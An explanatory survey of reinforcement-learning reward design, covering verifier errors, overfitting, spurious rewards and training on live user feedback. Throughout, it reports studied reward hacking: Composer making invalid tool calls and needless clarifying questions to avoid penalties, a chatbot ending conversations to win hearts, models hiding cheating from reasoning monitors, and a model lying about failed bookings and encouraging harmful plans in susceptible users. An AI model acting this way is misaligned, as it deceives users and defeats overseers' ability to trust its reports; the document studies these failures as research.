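Rewards can be corrected for a verifier's error rates. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 40% of correct ones, the correction gives an accepted response 1.8 and a rejected one −0.2. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with an error-free verifier. The correction has to be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. It also makes the updates noisier, and nobody has tested it against errors that the policy can exploit. A related correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates.

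A held-out check can show when the reward stops matching real success. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* scored the same rollouts with an exploitable verifier and a secure one, and tracked the gap between the two scores. The gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine but faulty attempts that had passed weak tests, so developers still had to read examples to find the cause.

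Using a trusted check for training as well takes more resources. In the arithmetic experiments with planted errors, replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one every ten updates meant that learning was delayed rather than stuck at a plateau. To prevent a collapse, the perfect verifier had to be used every two updates, and the policy still produced the trigger. A secure verifier is therefore most practical as an alarm, provided that developers stop training and repair the environment when it detects a problem.

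Auditing rollouts can reveal problems that no one has written a test for, as OpenAI's comparison of responses with and without goblins did. Comparing several rollouts raised a language model's score for detecting planted exploits in code from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, but the detector still missed most exploits that looked like ordinary code. Rogero warns against adding such a monitor to the reward, since models have learned to keep their intentions out of their written reasoning while continuing to cheat.

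MacDiarmid and colleagues found a way to limit the wider misbehaviour that can develop when a model learns to cheat. In *inoculation prompting*, the model is told in its training instructions that exploiting the environment is acceptable. It still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that cheating means breaking the rules, and the wider misbehaviour largely disappears. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and Rogero notes that it has gaps, so it supplements repairing the environments but can't replace it.

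Developers can also change how often the policy gets a reward. A *sparse* reward comes only at the end, while a *dense* one also scores intermediate steps or partial success. Dense rewards help on hard tasks, but each extra score gives the policy another target to exploit. When researchers trained a policy against a model that scored reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the responses. In another experiment, using such a model as the main reward reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%.

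Adding up the step scores can also discard the detail that made them useful. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, notes that a single total doesn't show which turn helped. It also argues against treating safety as one of five scores, because good scores on the other four can then offset unsafe behaviour.

Sparse rewards can also encourage exploitation. Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to alter their verifier did so most readily when honest success was rare. One compromise is to use the step scores only when every response in a group fails. This gave the policy a learning signal on the hardest prompts without the exploitation that occurred when step scores were the main reward.

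## Can a model overfit the prompts it is trained on?

A policy *overfits* its training prompts when its reward on them keeps rising while its success on unseen prompts of the same kind stalls or falls. This can happen even when the reward is accurate and the updates are stable. Published evidence suggests that overfitting usually appears late in a run, but other problems can look similar.

The Dafny run described earlier, from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, involved possible overfitting as well as reward hacking, where the score itself is wrong. It used 618 training problems and 265 validation problems. Some of the specifications were too weak. One only required a non-negative result, so a program that always returned 0 passed. Others came with a helper function that computed the answer, and the policy learned to call it.

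*Contamination* is a separate problem, in which the model saw the test problems during earlier training, so its test score is too high.

| Problem | Score on training prompts | Score on held-out prompts | Real success on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Usually rises too | Stalls or falls |
| Contaminated test | Rises | Rises | Lower than the test suggests |

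### Why new responses don't remove the risk

In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees the same text on every pass through the data and can memorize it word for word. In online training, the policy writes new responses on each pass, so it has no fixed text to memorize unless developers reuse old rollouts. But the prompt and its correct answer stay the same, so the policy can earn more reward by memorizing that the answer to one problem is 12.8, without getting better at solving such problems.

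GRPO has a partial brake on this. A prompt produces nonzero advantages only if its responses get different rewards. If each response is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a group of $K$ responses contains both right and wrong answers is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

A group of eight responses has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures when the policy solves the problem half the time, 34% when it succeeds 95% of the time, and 8% when it succeeds 99% of the time. The policy therefore learns less from a prompt as its success rate approaches 100%. It never quite stops learning from the prompt, because a rare failure among successes gets a large negative advantage.

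### Few prompts or few samples per prompt?

A high training score can mislead because the training set contains too few prompts, or because developers measured the score on too few responses to each prompt. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, separate the two errors. Let $\hat R$ be the accuracy measured on $n$ responses to each of $m$ training prompts, $R_m$ the policy's exact average accuracy on those prompts, and $R$ its accuracy on all prompts of the same kind. Then

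$$R-\hat R=\underbrace{(R-R_m)}_{\text{few prompts}}+\underbrace{(R_m-\hat R)}_{\text{few samples}}$$

They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R\geq\hat R-\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $C$ is the number of bits needed to write down the change in the weights. The bound depends on $C$ because a change of $C$ bits is one of at most $2^C$ possibilities. The more possibilities training can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training prompts by luck.

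The proof also has to account for responses that depend on the weights. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used for sampling as if they were drawn in advance. The prompt, the random numbers and the weights then determine each response, and neither the prompts nor the random numbers depend on the result of training.

Suppose the weight change takes 5,000 bits, there are 456,285 training prompts with 64 responses each, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The limited number of prompts adds 6.2 percentage points to the penalty, and the limited number of responses adds 0.8. With one response per prompt, the second term would also be 6.2 points. Extra responses can therefore reduce only the second term, while reducing the first takes more prompts or a smaller weight change. With only 618 prompts, as in the Dafny run, the total penalty would exceed 100 points, making the bound uninformative. Here $n$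 is the number of responses used to measure accuracy, so the formula can't be used to choose the number of rollouts for training.

Ordinary training changes far too many weights to give a useful bound on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues first train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model normally. They then train a copy to imitate it, adjusting only a tiny set of numbers, and round each number to one of five values. The copies kept 84% to 97% of the normally trained models' performance. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's and 6 to 11 points below the copy's measured accuracy.

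With 95% confidence, then, the copies learned something that works on new prompts. The guarantee covers only average accuracy on prompts from the same source as the training set, not individual prompts, other kinds of task or the original, uncompressed models. The datasets were also huge, with 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts. Developers with 1,000 spare prompts can get a simpler guarantee by testing a finished model on them. If nobody used those prompts for training or for choosing the checkpoint, a standard inequality gives a penalty of about 3.9 points, regardless of how much the weights changed.

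### Training on a single problem

If repeating prompts quickly caused overfitting, training on one problem should fail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tried it with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. Each step used 1,024 responses to the same problem:

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
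|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on 7,500 problems gave an average of 36.7%. The single problem in the table worked especially well, but training on almost every problem tested, one at a time, raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems the model could hardly ever solve.

Accuracy on the training problem levelled off within 100 steps, but test scores kept rising. When the model was trained on the problem in the table, its average test score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Occasional wrong answers may explain how learning could continue. The 1,024 responses form 128 groups, and at 99% accuracy about ten of those groups would still contain a wrong answer.

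The model eventually overfit. Another training problem asked for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses, the model's solutions to this problem mixed the correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, while its solutions to test problems stayed readable and accurate. The run on 1,209 problems looks more like ordinary overfitting. Its test scores stopped improving after about 1,000 steps and began to fall while training accuracy was still rising.

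One problem can't have taught the model most of what the benchmarks test. Before training, the model could do every step of the wind problem except the final cube root, and the recorded answer of 12.8 was slightly wrong (the cube root is about 12.7). Wang, Yang and colleagues found that much of the gain from some problems, and from the full set, came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Rewarding only entropy, not correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. The experiment therefore shows that a single prompt can bring out skills the model already has, but it gives little evidence about how many prompts a model needs to learn new ones.

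### How strong is the evidence of overfitting?

The Dafny run fits the definition of overfitting. Between updates 430 and 500, the training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752, while the validation reward fell from 0.581 to 0.539.

The widening gap suggests overfitting but doesn't prove it, because these figures are noisy. Each training batch contained only 16 problems, and the validation score came from one response to each of 265 problems. The validation score therefore has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a four-point fall could be chance.

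A second run used problems that a language model had screened for weak or leaky specifications. Over 30 updates, its validation reward fell from 0.247 to 0.097 and its training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090. The cause was probably a failure of optimisation, because overfitting can't explain a fall on both sets. The validation reward alone would have looked like much worse overfitting.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for overfitting in the weights. They split the change in each weight matrix into separate directions,

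$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots$$

ordered from the largest $\sigma$ to the smallest. Every ten steps, they kept only the first term and continued training from there. They compared this with ordinary GRPO on arithmetic puzzles, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards but did only marginally better on the test set. They call this *implicit reward overfitting*, because the test score looks healthy and only the comparison reveals that much of the extra reward didn't carry over.

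The result is consistent with overfitting, but training reward and test accuracy are different measurements, and differences in how the two runs sampled responses could also affect the gap. Safety scores also dropped under the method, so it is not a remedy. The smaller terms contributed little to mathematics, but other skills usually suffered even when Ye, Dang and colleagues removed those terms just once, after training. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the instruction-following score fell from 53.4% to 46.7%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.5% to 83.4%.

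### Why can random rewards raise a score?

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. This is the source of the random-reward result mentioned in the discussion of verifiers. The first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues gave these gains on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
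|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Pure chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

A random reward doesn't depend on the response, so its updates should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping. The upper clipping limit restricts probability increases for rare tokens but not for very likely ones, so random updates can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which may have helped on the benchmark.

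Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could often complete MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, and it answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, which was released later, it completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. On this view, even training with random rewards can prompt the model to recall answers it has already seen.

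Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination explained the gains on MATH-500 by generating arithmetic problems that no earlier dataset could have contained. Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's performance. They attribute the MATH-500 gains to contamination rather than general mathematical strength. But a habit that helps on competition problems might not help with long arithmetic, which is a different kind of task.

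Other results suggest that recall is only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. It describes its training data as uncontaminated, but the test could still be contaminated. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included a standard instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The prompts contained no real problem to memorise, so the instruction itself seems to bring out useful behaviour that random updates can reinforce.

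Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. They add that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen2.5 models came out. The explanations can also work together, since a model already tends to produce both memorised answers and familiar habits.

### What does a benchmark gain prove?

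Random rewards can produce much of the gain that correct rewards do, so training with them is a useful control, though it doubles the number of runs.

The starting score can be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, which these models had not learned to follow. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to about what the untrained model got without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar point by comparing the baselines in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples, which requires no training.

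The trained model's score can also depend on the test procedure. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested published models on AIME 2024 with the same verifier and sampling settings, averaging over 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | Published score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7% | 30.9% |
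| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0% | 51.6% |

Some of the published figures were averaged in different ways, so the differences between them don't measure errors in the models' training. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and Tu and colleagues report that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by three to five points. They ask for at least three seeds, the same number of attempts for both models and at least one test set that shows no sign of contamination.

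A gain on an old benchmark with a single model family is weak evidence of new skill. The evidence is much stronger if the gain also appears on problems written after the model's release and in another model family, and if it holds when compared with the base model's best score.

### Remedies and their limits

Using more varied prompts addresses the cause most directly. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, using four times as many prompts halves the penalty. But in Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on 7,500 problems instead of one raised the average score by only one point. Variety probably matters more when training has to teach something new than when it brings out skills the model already has.

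Prompts reused from an earlier supervised stage aren't new to the model either. In *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026*, Umapathi (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos, first on another system's solutions and then with GRPO. GRPO gave no reproducible gain on held-out questions. Umapathi suspects memorisation, because the model had already seen most of the relevant prompts and only about 25 suitable videos were left.

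Developers can also limit repetition, but no fixed number of passes is safe for every run. The first Dafny run reached its best validation score after about 11 passes, while Wang, Yang and colleagues' model kept improving after more than a million responses to one problem. Supervised training seems to need stricter limits. In all five of Umapathi's supervised runs, the second pass gave worse results than the first. In one of them, the second pass lowered the score by 4.3 points on a test with shuffled answer options but raised it on the original test, where always choosing C was right 63.4% of the time. Overfitting can therefore go unnoticed on a held-out set that shares a shortcut with the training data.

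*Difficulty filtering* keeps the prompts that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because these produce updates. Wang, Yang and colleagues ranked problems by how much the model's accuracy on them had varied during an earlier run. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on problems chosen this way worked better than training it on randomly chosen ones. But filtering also leaves fewer different prompts, which can make overfitting more likely. The screened Dafny set had only 919 training problems, and only some of them produced updates at any one time. Developers can refresh the selection as the policy improves, so that the policy doesn't keep training on the same small set.

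*Early stopping* means testing checkpoints on held-out prompts and keeping the best one. The Dafny experiments show how much this can save:

| Dafny run | Best held-out score | Final held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| Screened problems | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| Screened problems, up to four attempts each | 0.325 | 0.311 |

The last run used a larger model and a different measure of success, so scores can be compared only within a row. Early stopping helped most in the second run, where overfitting was probably not the problem, so it is a useful safeguard even when developers don't know what went wrong.

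Selecting a model by its validation score also has drawbacks. The validation set took up 30% of the original Dafny problems, which were already scarce. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be inflated by luck, so developers need a separate test set for an unbiased final estimate. For models that learn from users, that test set should include later data.

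## What happens when live users supply the reward?

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The company says the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Few model developers could pay annotators for that many judgements, and these came from people doing their own work. Live-feedback training uses users' reactions to suggestions like these as the reward.

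### Learning when to show nothing

An unwanted suggestion distracts the programmer, so the model has to learn when to stay silent. Jain explains this with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance, $p$, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by not showing it. Developers can set any other threshold $c$ by giving a reward of $1-c$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other parts of the code.

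Each request produces one suggestion and one reaction, so GRPO has no group of responses to compare. The developers of RLinf, an open-source training system, ran into this problem when they tried to reproduce Cursor's method. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how they instead used PPO without a value model, which makes the updates noisier. They also lacked enough real users, so they had a language model score the suggestions, and their result therefore provides little evidence about live feedback.

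Cursor reports that training on live user feedback, in rounds of 1.5 to 2 hours, produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the number of requests stayed the same and the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and mainly gained fewer interruptions. For example, if the old accept rate was 30%, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

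With this reward, Cursor learns whether a user wants a suggestion only by showing it. Once the model stops making suggestions in some situation, Cursor gets almost no new data on whether users would now accept them there. Random sampling helps, because the model still occasionally shows a suggestion it would usually hold back.

### Composer and its two exploits

Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor had trained it in simulated environments, which reproduce a computer well but not the person giving the instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes adding live feedback. In each cycle, Cursor's software collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, turns their responses into rewards and updates the weights. Cursor then runs its own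 tests on the new checkpoint and releases it if there are no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time:

| Measure | Change reported by Cursor |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
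| Response delay | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error. Whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether the user accepts it, since people can accept code and delete it a minute later. But the measures may be close to what the reward counts. If so, the test shows that training raised the quantity it optimized, but not necessarily that the code got better.

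Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, attempts with valid calls average −0.6, so the updates make them less likely. Other outputs then become more likely, including invalid calls, which are never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

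The other exploit was asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a response with a question and no edit carried no risk. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous. But with the numbers above, a question scores 0 and beats any edit with less than a 50% chance of success, even when the request is clear. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The company has not published the new formula. One possible fix is a penalty for each question. A penalty of 0.4 would make editing the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 30%.

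Tab also gets a reward of 0 for doing nothing. This works as intended because the programmer hasn't asked for anything, whereas someone who gives Composer a task is waiting for a result.

### Do real users make exploits harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that exploits are more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users who need their work done will object, which helps reveal the flaw.

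Some evidence supports this. Users' complaints about an overfamiliar tone led OpenAI to investigate the goblins. But a complaint only helps if it reaches the reward or the developers. A programmer annoyed by a broken tool call could not lower Composer's reward, because the software had discarded the example. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues also write, correctly, that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but both exploits happened because the reward failed to do so.

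A recommendation system for videos allows a more direct comparison. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) tested training on users' own behaviour against training on a reward model, and reported these changes in live use:

| Source of the reward | Time in the app | Watch time | Video views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | +0.269% | +0.537% | +0.505% |
| User behaviour | +0.299% | +0.610% | +0.647% |
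| Both | +0.283% | +0.118% | +0.647% |

Rewards from user behaviour gave slightly better results than the reward model on all three measures. The report argues that user signals reduce the risk of reward hacking because they reflect real preferences. But all three measure engagement, so they can't show whether the system had learned to hold people's attention with worse videos.

Users can penalize only what they notice and dislike. They will soon notice code that doesn't run, but they may never discover that a statement is false, and they may enjoy flattery, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

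### Rewarding hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as the reward because they were clearly positive, common enough at Meta's scale and linked to users returning. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, since people who like the chatbot are more likely both to give hearts and to return.

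Because users gave only one heart per thousand messages, rewarding each reaction directly would leave almost every response without a positive signal. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model, called P[Love], to predict the chance of a heart from the response and up to ten earlier turns. They used a million examples and raised the proportion with hearts to 10%. Across ten earlier chat models, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

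They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, and they differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
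| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. The 28% increase in hearts is only about 280 more per million messages. Its 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37%, and the interval for the lower weight is 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

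The farewells arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on this pattern made the model end conversations itself. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

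This differs from the overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments because P[Love] correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The weakness was treating hearts as a measure of quality. The result also counts against the idea that real users make exploits hard to sustain, because the version that said goodbye most often received the most hearts.

Han and colleagues limited the damage by choosing a lower weight. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. Unlike a weighted sum, this would remove the benefit of saying goodbye without answering the question.

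### Who reacts, and what does silence mean?

Hearts depend on more than whether a response pleased the user. Leaving aside hearts from people who weren't pleased, the chance of one is

$$P(\text{heart})=P(\text{pleased})\times P(\text{reacts}\mid\text{pleased})$$

Suppose a factual answer pleases 90% of users and a comforting message pleases 60%, but only 0.05% of users pleased by the factual answer give it a heart, compared with 0.3% of those pleased by the comforting message. The comforting message then gets four times as many hearts. Training can raise the reward by pleasing more users or by getting more of the pleased users to react, and writing in a way that invites reactions may be easier than giving better answers.

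At Meta, hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. After training, they increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The policy can't control what people ask about, but it can use the tone of those conversations in others. Han and colleagues found that its replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

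P[Love] had the same bias against valid refusals, which it tended to score low because people seldom give a heart to a response that turns them down. Removing some of these examples with a safety classifier barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Silence is even harder to interpret. P[Love] treats every message without a heart as a negative example, although most people who don't react are probably not dissatisfied. In RLinf's setup, a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if they are still reading it or have stepped away. Longer or more difficult suggestions take more time to read, so the rule systematically underrates them, which matters more than random errors would.

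*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models in production, reports several of these biases in models that predict whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue talking:

- Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and flattery are common.
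- The balance of positive and negative reactions varies by activity, so a model can predict reactions by recognising romantic role-play or image generation without judging the response.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can affect the score more than the latest response does.

In a small test, these predictions agreed well with an ordinary preference reward model. But after an experiment failed, the developers found them unsuitable as a direct reward, and now use them only as extra scores when choosing among several responses. Like the reward models discussed earlier, such scores can help pick one of a few existing responses even if they break down under thousands of training updates.

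Researchers disagree about how much of the problem lies in the feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes it as a noisy learning signal and warns that training on it could leak private information and amplify biases. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation instead. They had models revise answers with and without the user's comments, using natural conversations and synthetic cases with a known correct answer. The models fixed the faults in their answers significantly more often when they had the comments. But when the fix depended on the comment, model judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one.

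A model judge used to clean up user feedback may filter out the most useful examples, because the user may know something the judge doesn't, such as what the request really meant. Written comments also contain much more information than a heart reaction, so evidence that comments are useful doesn't address the biases in simple reactions.

### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Some people are easier to influence than others, and a deployed model often has clues about whom it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model even then, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the model with KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead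 of ranked pairs. They stopped training when the simulated users' satisfaction stopped rising.

In one setting, the user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted approval for harmful plans such as theft or drug use. Within only a few rounds, the model learned to encourage these plans, even though its developers had trained it to be safe.

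Not every real user would reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. If the model had to treat everyone alike, feedback from the other 98% would outweigh theirs. But each conversation included a description of the user's character, and the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users while giving the rest appropriate advice. This earns more reward than treating everyone well, because encouraging the 2% doesn't reduce the reward from the others. A smaller share slows the learning, but the reward still favours the same behaviour.

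The usual safeguards did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples hardly helped, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of their trips. When only 2% of users were susceptible, tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

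These results show what the incentive can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. Language models played the users, and the susceptible ones were clearly described, although the effect persisted when those descriptions didn't call them gullible. Williams and colleagues call their setting for advice about harmful actions unrealistic. They got similar behaviour from Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, where training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. Unlike paid evaluators, who are usually anonymous to the model, users reveal a great deal about themselves in their messages.

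More recently, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) obtained similar targeting when the model could see users' traits. However, the paper describes hidden user goals as the normal case when training a model to be empathetic. In theory, training with hidden goals optimises for an average over the different kinds of user, so a model that can't tell who wants honest criticism may become too approving with everybody. That would affect more people than targeting would, but it would be easier to detect because an ordinary test could reveal it.

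Average benchmark scores are a poor way to detect targeting. Williams and colleagues recommend reading flagged conversations from the training data, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Usually only the company that trained the model can do this.

### What written replies add

A low rating shows that a response was bad, but not which part was wrong. A user who replies "you should have checked the file first" also explains what the model should have done.

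Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use both. A judge model reads the user's next message and votes 1, −1 or 0 on the previous response, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the message contains a usable correction, the judge also writes it as a short hint. The training software adds the hint to the original prompt and has the same model recalculate the probabilities of possible tokens at each point in its response. For a token $v$, the comparison is

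$$\Delta_v=\text{clip}\left(\log\pi(v\mid\text{prompt, hint})-\log\pi(v\mid\text{prompt}),\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where both probabilities also depend on the response up to that point. If the model gave "Edit" a probability of 0.30 without the hint and 0.06 with it, the difference is −1.6, which the software limits to −1. If "Open" goes from 0.05 to 0.10, the difference is +0.7. The update makes "Edit" less likely and "Open" more likely at that point, and leaves alone the tokens that the hint doesn't affect. Tokens the model was already likely to write count for more.

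A vague or mistaken hint can also destabilise training by drastically changing the model's token probabilities, so Wang, Chen and colleagues generate several hints and keep the one that gives the most overlap between the model's most likely tokens with and without the hint.

They tested the method with simulated users in three roles: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The table shows the average number of sessions before the model met a user's preferences on its first reply, three sessions in a row:

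| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores memories without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints carry more information than ratings, but many replies contain no correction, which helps explain why hints alone were slow. The benefit of hints also depends on choosing them well. With a 32-billion-parameter model, ratings alone took 15.8 sessions, ratings with randomly chosen hints took 16.1, and ratings with selected hints took about 12.5.

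Hints looked more effective in an earlier version of the work, which used a different measure. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports that hints alone raised the student's score from 0.17 to 0.72 after 16 updates, close to the 0.76 that the combined method reached after eight. The combined method performed better in both versions, but the value of hints alone is uncertain.

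For a single user, stored memories worked as well as training, though the preferences tested were simple, such as avoiding bold text or using friendly phrases. Memories take up space in every prompt, but a developer can delete a mistaken one far more easily than undo a change to the weights. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, and the model learned to provide it, but even a perfect measure of the student's preferences would have left out the teacher's interests.

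Cursor uses hints similarly for Composer 2.5. A session can include hundreds of tool calls, so one mistaken call barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a reminder, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake and uses the changed probabilities to update the model for that turn only. These hints need not come from users, but the method lets developers train the model to correct the particular behavior a user complained about.

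### Learning from the user's own correction

Programmers often correct a bad suggestion without commenting on it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected code as the training target. The system, at Tencent Cloud, records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. Once the programmer has finished working between those two pieces, it extracts whatever code is there. A language model shortens the result to something the programmer could have checked in a few seconds, and further checks remove faulty code and private information. The developers then fine-tune the suggestion model to produce this text. This is supervised learning on data from live users, with no reward and no rollouts from the current policy.

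The company reports that, with 50,000 such examples and successive improvements to the process, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Employees supplied the data, so the model could have learned habits specific to Tencent, but acceptance among outside users was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the model trained on ordinary data.

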